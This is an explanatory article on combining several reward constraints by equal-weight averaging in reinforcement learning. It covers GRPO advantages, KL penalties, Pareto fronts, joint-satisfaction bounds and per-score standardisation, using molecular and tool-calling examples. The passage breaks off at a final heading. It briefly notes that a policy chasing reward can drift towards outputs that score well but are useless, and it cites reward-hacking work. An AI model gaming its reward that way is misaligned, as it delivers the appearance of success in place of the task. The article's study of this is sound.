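# Averaging several reward constraints with equal weights in reinforcement learning, and why it can fail to satisfy them all

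## What does it mean to average reward constraints with equal weights?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, is a single number, but many tasks have several requirements. A chatbot's answer should be correct, stay under a word limit and follow a given format; a candidate drug should have a certain mass and lack certain chemical groups. The simplest way to combine such requirements into one reward is to score each separately and take the plain average. This method is common in chemistry and in the training of language models, and researchers in both fields have reported that it can leave some requirements unmet.

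A useful running example is *Multiple-objective Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design and Identification* (Wei, Olarte and Goh, 2020), which trained a neural network to write molecules in SMILES, a standard text notation for atoms and bonds. Cyclopropene, a ring of three carbon atoms, is written "C1=CC1". Each molecule had to have a given mass and, for each of 20 chemical groups, contain or lack it as specified, which makes 21 requirements, or *constraints*. The aim was to identify unknown substances. A chemist can often measure a substance's mass and detect some of its groups, and with enough such constraints only one molecule may fit.

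The network in this example is the *policy*, the model that training changes. Given a partial string, it assigns a probability to each possible next character. We sample one character at a time until a stop symbol appears. The complete string is the *output*, and it receives a reward only once it is finished. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that language-model training usually works the same way, with the prompt as the starting point and the entire response treated as one action with one reward. Because the policy assigns a probability to every character, it also assigns one to every complete output, and training shifts the probabilities of these outputs.

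### How a reward changes a policy

Nobody shows the network the right molecule. The training algorithm samples some outputs, scores them and adjusts the network's parameters a little, many times over. In the family of methods that matters here, policy-gradient methods, each adjustment has the form

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y)

where θ stands for the parameters and π(y) for the probability of output y under the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that y becomes more probable. Ψ is a number for how good y was: a positive Ψ makes y more probable, a negative one makes it less so.

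Using the raw reward as Ψ makes learning noisy. If all rewards are positive, the algorithm raises the probability of every output it samples, good or bad. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch, which Lambert notes can reduce the noise without changing the expected direction of the update. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, and the update makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

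Much recent work on language models computes the advantage by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper's experiments) and standardises their rewards within the group:

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

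Every token of output j, meaning every word or piece of a word, then gets the same advantage A_j. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves memory, but its advantages depend only on how an output compares with the rest of its group. A mediocre output in a group of bad ones gets a large positive advantage, and if all outputs in a group have the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them.

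A policy that chases reward alone can drift towards outputs that score well and are otherwise useless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual safeguard, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the expected value, or average, over the policy's outputs. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the pretrained model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

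Papers on molecules call the reference model the "prior". Wei and colleagues' prior had learned from a large database, without regard to any constraint, to write valid SMILES about 98% of the time. The *KL penalty* was meant to preserve that skill while training on the constraints changed the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave the penalty out.

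### The equal-weight average

A *constraint score* is a number for how far one output meets one constraint. For each of the 20 groups, Wei and colleagues gave +1 if the molecule agreed with the list (the group present when wanted, absent when unwanted) and −1 if it did not. The mass got a graded score, with 1 for an exact match and −1 as the floor. Write C_i(y) for the score of output y on constraint i, and k for the number of constraints. The *equal-weight average* is then

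C(y) = (1/k) Σ C_i(y)

A *scalarisation* is any rule that turns several scores into one number. The equal-weight average of k scores is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1/k.

A molecule with the exact mass and all 20 groups right scores 1. One with the exact mass and a single wrong group scores (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90. If the scores were 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the same molecule would get 20/21, or about 0.95. The two conventions rank outputs identically, and they give the same advantages under GRPO because it standardises rewards within each group. Suppose a group of four molecules meets 20, 18, 18 and 16 of the 21 constraints, counting the mass as simply right or wrong. The advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 under either convention, and they stay the same if the scores are added up without dividing by k. Summing the rewards, as some papers do, is therefore often equivalent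 to averaging them. (Without the standardisation, dividing by k does matter, because it shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty.) The best of the four molecules fails a constraint, but its advantage is the same as if it had met all 21 and the others had met 19, 19 and 17.

Whether the weights are equal depends on how one groups the constraints. In the reward for their baseline run, Wei and colleagues averaged the 20 group scores and then combined the result with the mass score, so mass weighed as much as all the groups together.

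The average is still commonly used. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains language models to follow several explicit instructions at once. A rule-based program checks each constraint, and the reward is the fraction that the response meets. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general practice for multiple rewards as adding them up and applying GRPO to the total. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also says that combining the rewards into one number first is a standard approach. *C-MORAL* (2026), a molecular paper, rejects the arithmetic mean but calls it the standard choice.

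Equal-weight averaging is popular for good reasons. It needs no tuning, whereas a designer who wanted unequal weights for 21 constraints would have to choose 20 free numbers, usually with little evidence to guide the choice. It also gives partial credit. If the reward were 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, and none of the 64 molecules in a group met all 21, every reward and advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The average still gives a molecule that meets 17 constraints a higher reward than one that meets 12. *ScopeIF* (2026) adds credit for near misses on individual constraints to avoid such sparse signals, but warns that accumulated partial scores may outweigh fully meeting constraints.

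The average also works with any single-reward algorithm, unchanged. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) observes that one can always rewrite a problem with a weighted sum of rewards as a standard problem with a single reward. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, traces this convenience to additivity, meaning that the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values.

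### Average score and joint satisfaction

A drawback of additivity is that the expected reward doesn't depend on whether a policy meets the constraints in the same output. Suppose each constraint scores an output 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the share of a policy's outputs that meet constraint i. The expected reward is then the mean of p_1 to p_k, which depends only on how often the policy meets each constraint.

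Three policies for the molecular task can have the same expected average reward, 20/21 or about 0.95, and still differ in how useful they are. The first always gets the mass and 19 groups right and always gets the same remaining group wrong. The second also fails exactly one constraint per molecule, but a random one each time, so it meets each constraint about 95% of the time. The third writes a perfect molecule 20 times out of 21 and otherwise writes one that meets no constraints. Only the third ever produces a molecule that meets every constraint, so it is the only one of much use to the chemist, but the averaged reward gives no reason to prefer it.

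One might want a high average score, a high success rate on each individual constraint, or *joint satisfaction*. Joint satisfaction is the event that one output meets every constraint, or the probability of that event. If the expected average is exactly 1, no constraint ever fails, so all three goals are met. Below 1, the three measures can differ as much as they do here. Someone auditing a system for compliance with separate rules may care about each success rate, while someone who needs one molecule or one answer needs joint satisfaction.

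### Pareto-optimality

When constraints conflict, it helps to define "best" without assuming any weights. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual definition, in which a policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The same definition applies to single outputs. The table below gives four invented molecules two scores from 0 to 1, one for the mass and one for the share of the 20 groups that are right.

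| Molecule | Mass score | Group score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

D is not Pareto-optimal, because B is better on both scores. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, because moving from any one of them to another gains on one score and loses on the other. Averaging selects A, and could not have selected D while B was available. In general, whatever maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, a classical result restated in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026).

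The guarantee is useful, but it only rules out waste, and a Pareto-optimal result can still fail a constraint. Molecule A is Pareto-optimal and has half its groups wrong. A weighted sum also can't reach every Pareto-optimal result. B, the balanced molecule, beats A only if the mass has a weight below 0.4 and beats C only if the mass has a weight above 0.5, so no choice of weights selects it. Dornheim describes this as a known limit of weighted sums, which can miss balanced solutions. If there were a molecule E with 1.0 on both scores, though, it would be the only Pareto-optimal one and have the highest average. So when a perfect output exists, it maximizes the average, and the problem must be in reaching it or in how the average treats outputs that fall short of it.

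### The hypothesis of Wei, Olarte and Goh

In the molecular experiment, the run with equal weights identified none of the target molecules. Wei and colleagues hypothesised that equal weights were part of the problem, because constraints weighted equally still have unequal influences or even cancel one another out. Another cause they named was the inability to find a good solution satisfying all constraints in a large search space.

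They offered this as a motive for trying a different training schedule, but it combines several claims that could each be true or false independently. Constraints can have unequal influence because their scores have different scales or because some are much easier to meet than others. Their effects can cancel only if they push the policy in opposing directions. The search can also fail because the algorithm never finds a molecule that meets all 21 constraints, and so has nothing to reinforce, even if the reward would have scored such a molecule highly. The questions that follow test each claim.

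## Does a high average mean that every constraint is met?

A high average does not guarantee that every constraint is met unless it is the highest possible average, no score gives extra credit for exceeding a requirement, and at least one possible output meets every constraint. Below that maximum, what the average guarantees depends on how many constraints it covers.

### What a given average guarantees

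Take pass/fail scores of 1 and 0, and write a for the expected equal-weight average and J for joint satisfaction over k constraints. The average doesn't show whether failures fall on the same outputs, but it does fix how many failures there are. An output that fails F constraints scores 1 − F/k, so the expected number of failures per output is

E[F] = k(1 − a)

Every output that falls short has at least one failure. The share of such outputs therefore can't be larger than the expected number of failures, which gives a lower bound on joint satisfaction:

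J ≥ 1 − k(1 − a)

There is an upper bound too. A fully satisfying output scores 1 and no output scores less than 0, so J can't exceed a.

With 21 constraints and an average satisfaction rate of 0.95, each output fails 1.05 constraints on average. Every output could therefore fail at least one, and the lower bound on joint satisfaction (the share of outputs that meet every constraint) is −0.05, which guarantees nothing. If the failures always coincide, 5% of outputs fail all 21 constraints and the rest meet them all, so joint satisfaction is 0.95. If the constraints fail independently and at equal rates, it is 0.95^21, or about 0.34.

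The range is much narrower when there are few constraints. For an average of 0.95:

| Constraints | Guaranteed J | J if failures are independent, at equal rates | J if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

With two constraints, a designer can treat the average as roughly the share of outputs that meet both. With 21, the average must reach about 0.995 to guarantee that 90% of outputs meet every constraint, which allows one failure in every 210 checks.

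The 0.34 figure assumes that constraints are independent, but real constraints are often linked. For instance, adding a chemical group to a molecule also adds mass. Failures that share a cause, such as a prompt that is hard in every respect, tend to occur in the same outputs, which raises joint satisfaction. Competing constraints lower it, because an output that meets one is more likely to fail the other. Even among independent constraints, 0.34 is the highest joint satisfaction possible with an average of 0.95, and it requires equal pass rates. If 19 constraints never fail and the other two each pass 47.5% of the time, the average is still 0.95 but joint satisfaction is only about 0.23.

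Looking at all 21 pass rates separately tightens only the upper bound on joint satisfaction. Joint satisfaction can't exceed the lowest pass rate, so in the last example the upper bound falls from 0.95 to 0.475. The lower bound stays the same because it depends only on the total number of failures. Finding the actual joint satisfaction requires counting the outputs that meet every constraint. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program that computes the average already has every score for every output.

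The bound holds for scores of −1 and +1 too, once one converts the average to the 0-to-1 scale. Graded scores are more troublesome, because a near miss may cost very little. Suppose scores run up to 1, and a failed constraint always loses at least δ of that. The bound becomes

J ≥ 1 − k(1 − a)/δ

If a molecule can miss its target mass and still score 0.99 on that constraint, then δ is at most 0.01. With 21 constraints, the average must therefore exceed 0.9995 to guarantee that at least one molecule meets every constraint.

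### How good scores make up for a failed one

Graded scores have another weakness, which is visible in a single output. Suppose two outputs are each scored from 0 to 1 on four constraints, with a pass mark of 0.5 for each constraint.

| Output | Scores | Average | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.15 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 4 of 4 |

A has the higher average but fails the fourth constraint. It exceeds the pass mark by a total of 1.35 on the other three, which more than offsets its shortfall of 0.35 on the fourth. If A and B made up a whole group in GRPO, A would have an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1, so the update would make B, the only acceptable output, less probable.

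Better weights could prevent this here, because B has the higher weighted sum as soon as the fourth constraint's weight exceeds 0.3125. But the designer would have to know in advance which constraint the policy would score poorly on. Suppose the policy can also produce three variants of A, each weak on a different constraint. No choice of weights ranks B above A and all three variants, because every constraint would need a weight above 0.3125, and four such weights add up to more than 1.

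Changing the scores does work. If every score of at least 0.5 becomes 1 and every lower score becomes 0, A averages 0.75 and B averages 1. A gentler change is to divide each score by the pass mark and cut off the result at 1. A's scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0.3, for an average of 0.825, and B again averages 1. The second method still distinguishes a bad failure from a near miss, so it keeps the partial credit that makes averaging attractive in the first place. (Some other means, such as the geometric mean, would also rank B first without any change to the scores.)

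### What the highest possible average guarantees

Both repairs produce *capped scores*, which reach their maximum exactly when the output meets the constraint, so exceeding the constraint adds nothing. If at least one output meets every constraint, the outputs with the highest average capped score are exactly those that meet every constraint. The same is true of a weighted sum if all the weights are positive.

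The proof is short. Let M_i be the maximum of score i and w_i its weight. Since no score exceeds its maximum, every output y satisfies

Σ w_i C_i(y) ≤ Σ w_i M_i

An output that meets every constraint has C_i(y) = M_i for every i, so its sum equals the right-hand side. If an output fails some constraint j, then C_j(y) is below M_j, and no other term can exceed its own maximum to make up the difference, so the sum is strictly lower. By assumption, some output meets every constraint, so the right-hand side is attainable. A policy therefore maximizes expected reward only if it gives all its probability to outputs that meet every constraint.

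This matters for the hypothesis of Wei and colleagues that equal weights helped to cause the failure of their molecular search. Their scores for mass and groups were all capped. A target molecule has its own mass and its own groups, so at least one perfect output existed. The equal-weight average ranked that molecule above every imperfect one, and any other positive weights would have done the same. If equal weights did harm, they did it before the policy reached the optimum, by changing what it learned from imperfect molecules. (The KL penalty complicates this a little, since it makes the optimum depend on the reference model as well as on the constraints.)

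The weights do affect the scores of outputs that fail some constraints. With pass/fail scores, an output that fails only constraint i scores exactly w_i below the maximum. With 21 equally weighted constraints, that gap is 1/21, or just under 0.05, whichever constraint fails. An output can therefore average about 0.95 and still lack the one property its user cared about.

The result fails if the scores have no cap. Suppose a drug candidate needs a certain potency and a certain solubility, and each score is the measured value divided by the required one. A candidate with scores of 1.1 and 1.1 meets both requirements and averages 1.10. A candidate with 2.0 and 0.5 has only half the required solubility but averages 1.25. Without a cap, enough excess potency can compensate for any lack of solubility. Capping both scores at 1 ranks the candidates correctly, with averages of 1 and 0.75.

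Outputs A and B showed a milder form of the same problem. Their scores had an upper limit of 1, but the pass mark was 0.5, so the scores kept rising long after an output had met the constraint. To prevent this, the upper limit has to equal the pass mark.

A drawback of capping is that all passing outputs get the same reward. This seems fine for a word limit, since an answer of 80 words is no more compliant than one of 95. It is less suitable for potency if the chemist would like more than the required minimum.

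The result also fails if no output can meet every constraint. The maximum in the proof then can't be reached, and the weights determine which output comes closest to it. With equal weights and pass/fail scores, the outputs that meet the most constraints get the highest average, which is reasonable only if the constraints are interchangeable. Suppose a document must omit confidential figures, contain a complete table and give a total for each row, but the table and the totals both need the confidential figures. A document that publishes the figures meets two of the three constraints, while one that withholds them meets only one, so equal weights reward publication. The designer can reverse this by giving confidentiality more than half of the total weight, but must first notice the conflict. That is hard to do from the average alone, because a training run that levels off at 2/3 looks the same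 whether the constraints are incompatible or the policy hasn't yet found an output that meets all three.

### Compromises that no weights select

In many conflicts, doing better on one constraint means doing somewhat worse on another. Maximizing a weighted sum can then miss an acceptable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can produce three outputs, whose scores on two constraints are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and the pass mark on each constraint is 0.4. Only the third output passes both. If the first constraint has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third output never has the highest sum.

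Each output can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one score on each axis. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the compromise lies just below it, nearer the origin. Choosing weights is like setting the slope of a ruler, and maximising the weighted sum is like sliding that ruler in from the upper right until it touches a point. Whatever its slope, the ruler touches one of the ends before it reaches the compromise, because the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal results) bends inwards. A front with this shape is called *concave*. If the compromise scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would lie beyond the line, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

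Dornheim described this limit of weighted sums, which was known before it came up in reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997) examined it in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (*Structural Optimization*), when weighted sums were already a standard technique for generating Pareto-optimal designs.

If the constraints have known pass marks, though, capping the scores often removes the difficulty. Dividing the scores in the example by 0.4 and capping them at 1 turns the three outputs into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the compromise scores highest under any positive weights. The front was concave only because the scores kept rising above 0.4. A concave front is still an obstacle when there is no pass mark, as with objectives that should be as high as possible, or when the pass marks are so high that capping changes nothing.

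Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much a concave front worsens results in practice. Their main test was Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie farther away and each step subtracts one point, so the two objectives are treasure and speed. The version they used has a concave front with 10 Pareto-optimal solutions.

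They compared three forms of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation and picks the best. All three keep a separate estimate for each objective and differ in how they use the estimates:

- Linear scalarisation picks the action with the highest weighted sum.
- Chebyshev scalarisation compares each action with an ideal point that is slightly better than the best value seen on every objective. It picks the action whose largest weighted distance from that point is smallest, so one very poor value counts heavily.
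- Pareto Q-learning uses no weights and keeps track of many non-dominated solutions at once.

The two methods that use weights can learn only one solution per run, so Shah and Jeewa trained each with 11 weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 time steps per setting. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds. They also report hypervolume, the area of the graph containing the points that at least one of the found solutions matches or beats on both objectives.

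| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True Pareto front | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear method found only the two ends of the front, a treasure worth 1 after one step and the most distant treasure, worth 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.64 (both figures discounted for delay). Suppose a user requires a treasure worth at least 10 and a time penalty of at most 8.5. Each end fails one of these constraints. A solution worth 13.71 with a penalty of 8.33 meets both, but it lies well inside the straight line between the two ends, so the linear method cannot find it with any weights. The hypervolume barely reflects this failure, since the linear method reached 97% of the maximum with a fifth of the solutions. An average can likewise be high even when one constraint is not met.

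The shape of the front explains the linear result but not the Chebyshev one. The Chebyshev rule can in principle select points on a concave front, but it found only three solutions, and the third varied from run to run. Shah and Jeewa noticed that both weighted methods found solutions during training and later lost them, and they suspect that each method favours certain regions of the front. The learning algorithm may therefore be responsible for at least part of the shortfall. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, point out the general difficulty that nonlinear scalarisation breaks the additivity that classical step-by-step methods need.

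The ranking reversed in a second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of object. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight settings and 800,000 time steps, and the linear method reached a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev. The linear method also found more solutions, although the paper gives the counts as 14 and 11 in the text and as 12 and 9 in a table. Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run there. Nobody knows the true front of this environment, so the result can't show how much either method missed. Two small grid worlds are also weak evidence of how often concave fronts occur elsewhere. But in the first environment, where the front is known to be concave, 11 sets of weights led to only two distinct solutions.

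### The reply from random policies

Random policies raise a serious objection to the argument from concave fronts. In the example with three outputs, a policy can produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability. Its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), both higher than the compromise's. If we allow random policies and judge them by expected scores, the compromise isn't Pareto-optimal, so we lose nothing if maximizing the weighted sum never selects it.

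The reply holds generally. A policy's expected scores are the average of the outputs' scores, weighted by the probability the policy gives each output. The set of all expected scores that policies can achieve is therefore the convex hull of the outputs' scores, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points on the graph and has no dents.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the corresponding result for problems with many steps. They considered finite sets of states and actions, discounted rewards, and *stationary* policies, which choose actions at random but use the same probabilities whenever a state recurs. They showed that the expected returns of these policies form a convex set, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular. Because the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal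 for some choice of non-negative weights. Luo and Pappas describe the same kind of shape for long-run average costs, where the achievable results form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners each correspond to a policy that makes no random choices.

Others have used the theorem to justify weighted sums. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) repeat the usual warning that linear scalarisation finds only part of the Pareto-optimal set, but cite the result of Lu and colleagues to justify using it anyway. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) call that result the "strongest theoretical defense" of linear scalarisation. They keep the weighted sum in their own method and look for the cause of poor results in how training combines the objectives.

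The submarine example illustrates the defence. If the submarine chooses between the nearest and the farthest treasure by tossing a fair coin before each dive, its expected treasure is about 9.8 and its expected time penalty is about 4.8. One of the solutions that the linear method missed yields less treasure, 6.78, with a larger time penalty, 7.46. Someone who plans thousands of dives and cares only about the totals should therefore prefer the coin toss.

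Lu and colleagues also explain why weighted sums perform worse in practice than the theorem suggests. Most reinforcement learning algorithms favour policies without randomness, which lie at the corners of the polytope. Almost every choice of weights also leads to a corner. In the three-output example, any w above 0.5 selects (1, 0) and any w below 0.5 selects (0, 1). At exactly 0.5 the coin toss is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two, including always producing (1, 0), so a user can't specify the even mixture through the weights.

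One remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward. In practice, this term is a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The bonus rounds off the flat sides of the polytope, so that each set of weights has a single best result and a small change in the weights moves that result only slightly. On four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each, the resulting algorithm outperformed earlier weighted-sum methods. The bonus has to be moderate, though, because performance on one task dropped when the bonus's coefficient reached 0.8.

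In the three-output example, equal weights and an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of almost one half each, and the compromise about 0.3%. This policy succeeds if the goal is the best expected scores. But the pass mark was 0.4 on each constraint, and more than 99% of the policy's outputs score 0 on one constraint.

### Expected scores and single outputs

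The coin-tossing policy meets both constraints on average, scoring 0.5 on each, but every output it produces fails one of them. A policy that always chose the compromise would have lower average scores but a joint satisfaction of 1, meaning that every output would meet both constraints. Which policy is better depends on whether the constraints apply to the average over many outputs or to each output separately.

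Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for the two criteria. Let v be the vector of scores from one run and f a function that says how useful those scores are to the user. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, distinguishes the *scalarised expected return*, which concerns the average outcome over many runs, from the *expected scalarised return*, which concerns the outcome within each run. In symbols, they are

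f(E[v]) and E[f(v)]

The first criterion averages the scores over runs and then applies a utility function f, while the second applies f to each run's scores before averaging. Let f be 1 if both scores are at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The coin toss then gets 1 under the first criterion and 0 under the second, while the compromise gets 1 under both. With this f, the second criterion is joint satisfaction.

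If f is a weighted sum, additivity makes the two criteria equal. The weights in an equal-weight average of raw scores therefore can't specify which criterion the designer intended. Capping the scores before averaging them is one way to specify it, because the caps apply to each output separately. If both scores are divided by 0.4 and capped at 1, the coin toss has an expected average of 0.5 and the compromise has 1.

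*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example where the outcome of a single run matters. A patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects will undergo the treatment once, so a good average across patients is of little use to them.

In their main example, Space Traders, the average over runs is the right criterion. A ship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow but safe indirect route, a faster direct route with a risk of pirates, or an instantaneous teleporter that fails 15% of the time. The aim is to minimise the expected time while succeeding in at least 88% of missions. Four of the nine possible route combinations are enough to show the problem.

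| Outward leg | Return leg | Probability of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |

The best of the nine plans goes out by the direct route and returns by the indirect one. No weighted sum of success and time selects it, because it lies inside the line between the first and last rows of the table. Any choice of weights selects either a plan that succeeds too rarely or the completely safe one, which takes 7.5 units longer than necessary.

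Setting an explicit threshold doesn't always solve the problem either. Vamplew and colleagues analysed a form of Q-learning that discards actions below the 88% threshold and then picks the fastest of the rest. On the return leg, it rejects the teleporter and chooses the direct route, which succeeds 90% of the time. Only the indirect outward route then keeps the whole mission above 88%. The resulting plan, shown in the third row, is no safer than the best plan and takes 5.4 units longer. The algorithm failed despite using the right criterion because it chose each leg without accounting for how the risks of the two legs combine.

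A random policy beats the best fixed plan on both measures. If the ship takes the plan in the last row with probability 0.65 and the completely safe plan otherwise, it succeeds 90.25% of the time and needs 13.225 units on average. This is an improvement for a company that flies many missions with a target success rate of 88%, although Vamplew and colleagues note that such variable behaviour may be unwelcome in some settings. If every mission had to meet that target, the company would have to take the safe plan every time, which needs 22 units on average.

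## Why do equal weights give constraints unequal influence?

Equal weights can give constraints unequal influence because a weight only multiplies a score. A constraint's influence on training also depends on how much its score varies between outputs, how easily the policy can change that score, and whether other constraints measure nearly the same thing.

### Scores that vary more

GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a score that is the same for every output has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. With equal weights, a score has more influence the more it varies within the group, and one that varies a lot can decide the whole ranking.

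To measure this, let σ_i be the standard deviation of score i across outputs, and let S be the sum of all the scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the variance of S is Σσ_j². The covariance of S with score i is σ_i², because the other scores contribute nothing to it. The correlation between the total and score i is therefore

Corr(C_i, S) = σ_i² / (σ_i · √(Σσ_j²)) = σ_i / √(Σσ_j²)

Dividing S by k or standardising it doesn't change this correlation, so the formula also holds for the equal-weight average and, in large groups, for the GRPO advantage. If two scores have spreads of 1 and 0.1, their correlations with the total are 0.995 and 0.0995. The first score accounts for 99% of the variance in the reward and the second for 1%, even though both have weight one half.

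Constraints can have unequal influence even when their scores have the same range. Wei and colleagues scored each chemical group as −1 or +1. If half of the sampled molecules get a group right, its score has a standard deviation of 1. If only 1% of the molecules contain a required group, the standard deviation is about 0.2. The rarer group then has about a fifth of the influence of the other, even though it might be the better clue to the substance's identity.

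Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general formula, which adds the covariances between scores. A score with a small spread can still correlate well with the total if it rises and falls with a score that has a large spread, and it correlates even less if the two conflict. Their remedy is to standardise each score within the group before adding them up:

A_j = Σ_i (C_i(y_j) − mean of C_i) / (standard deviation of C_i)

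Every term now has a standard deviation of 1. If the K scores are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two scores and 0.22 for 21. The units of a score no longer matter, since multiplying a score by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10.

### Constraints that are easier to learn

Suppose a single parameter z, called a logit, controls how often the policy meets a constraint, with a pass rate of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect of a small change in z on the pass rate is

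dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The gradient of a constraint's pass rate with respect to its logit is 0.25 when the policy passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 1% of the time. With equal weights, training therefore pushes about 25 times harder on the easier constraint. If the constraints don't interact and each logit moves in many small steps proportional to its current gradient, the harder constraint's pass rate rises from 1% to only about 1.15% in the time the easier one's rises from 50% to 90%.

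Standardising the scores narrows this gap. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses a single pass/fail reward, whose variance is also p(1 − p), and shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. In a large group, the push on the logit becomes

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

which is 0.5 for the easier constraint and about 0.1 for the harder one. When GRPO standardises only the average, though, it divides every constraint's contribution by the same number, so the 25-fold gap remains. Standardising each score separately reduces it to fivefold.

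In practice, groups are small. At a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no passing output. The score is then the same for every output in the group, so no rescaling can produce a training signal from it.

### Constraints that overlap

If three of four equally weighted constraints check whether an answer is polite, courteous and respectful, politeness has about three quarters of the weight. Suppose those three scores are identical, the fourth is uncorrelated with them, and all four have the same spread. The total then has a correlation of 3/√10, or 0.95, with politeness and 1/√10, or 0.32, with the fourth constraint. Standardising the scores changes nothing, because their spreads are already equal. The designer has to notice the overlap and merge the duplicates or reduce their weights.

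Overlap is common in rewards for writing code. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven rewards. Four of them form a chain, because a program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run without errors before it can pass all the tests. With equal weights on these four, a program that runs but gives wrong answers would get three quarters of the credit. *CorrGRPO* instead weights syntax and compilation at 0.05 each, running at 0.25 and passing the tests at 0.60, so such a program gets 0.35 out of 0.95.

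Nesting one average inside another also changes the weights. In the baseline run of Wei and colleagues, the mass had the same weight as all 20 groups combined, so each group had a weight of 1/40, about half the 1/21 it would have had in a flat average.

A nested score can even change its weights from one prompt to the next. Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained models to call external tools, such as a weather service, by writing the tool's name and its parameters in a set format. The format was worth 0 or 1. Correctness ran from −3 to 3 and combined matches on tool names, parameter names and parameter values:

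correctness = 6 · (points earned / points available) − 3

A single call with three parameters can earn five points: one for the tool name, one for the set of parameter names and one for each value. Each correct value then adds 1.2 to the reward, more than correct format does. Two calls with five parameters each can earn 13 points, so a correct value adds only 0.46, and correct format adds more than two correct values do. The relative weights for each prompt follow from the length of the tool call rather than from anyone's choice.

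### Experiments with standardised scores

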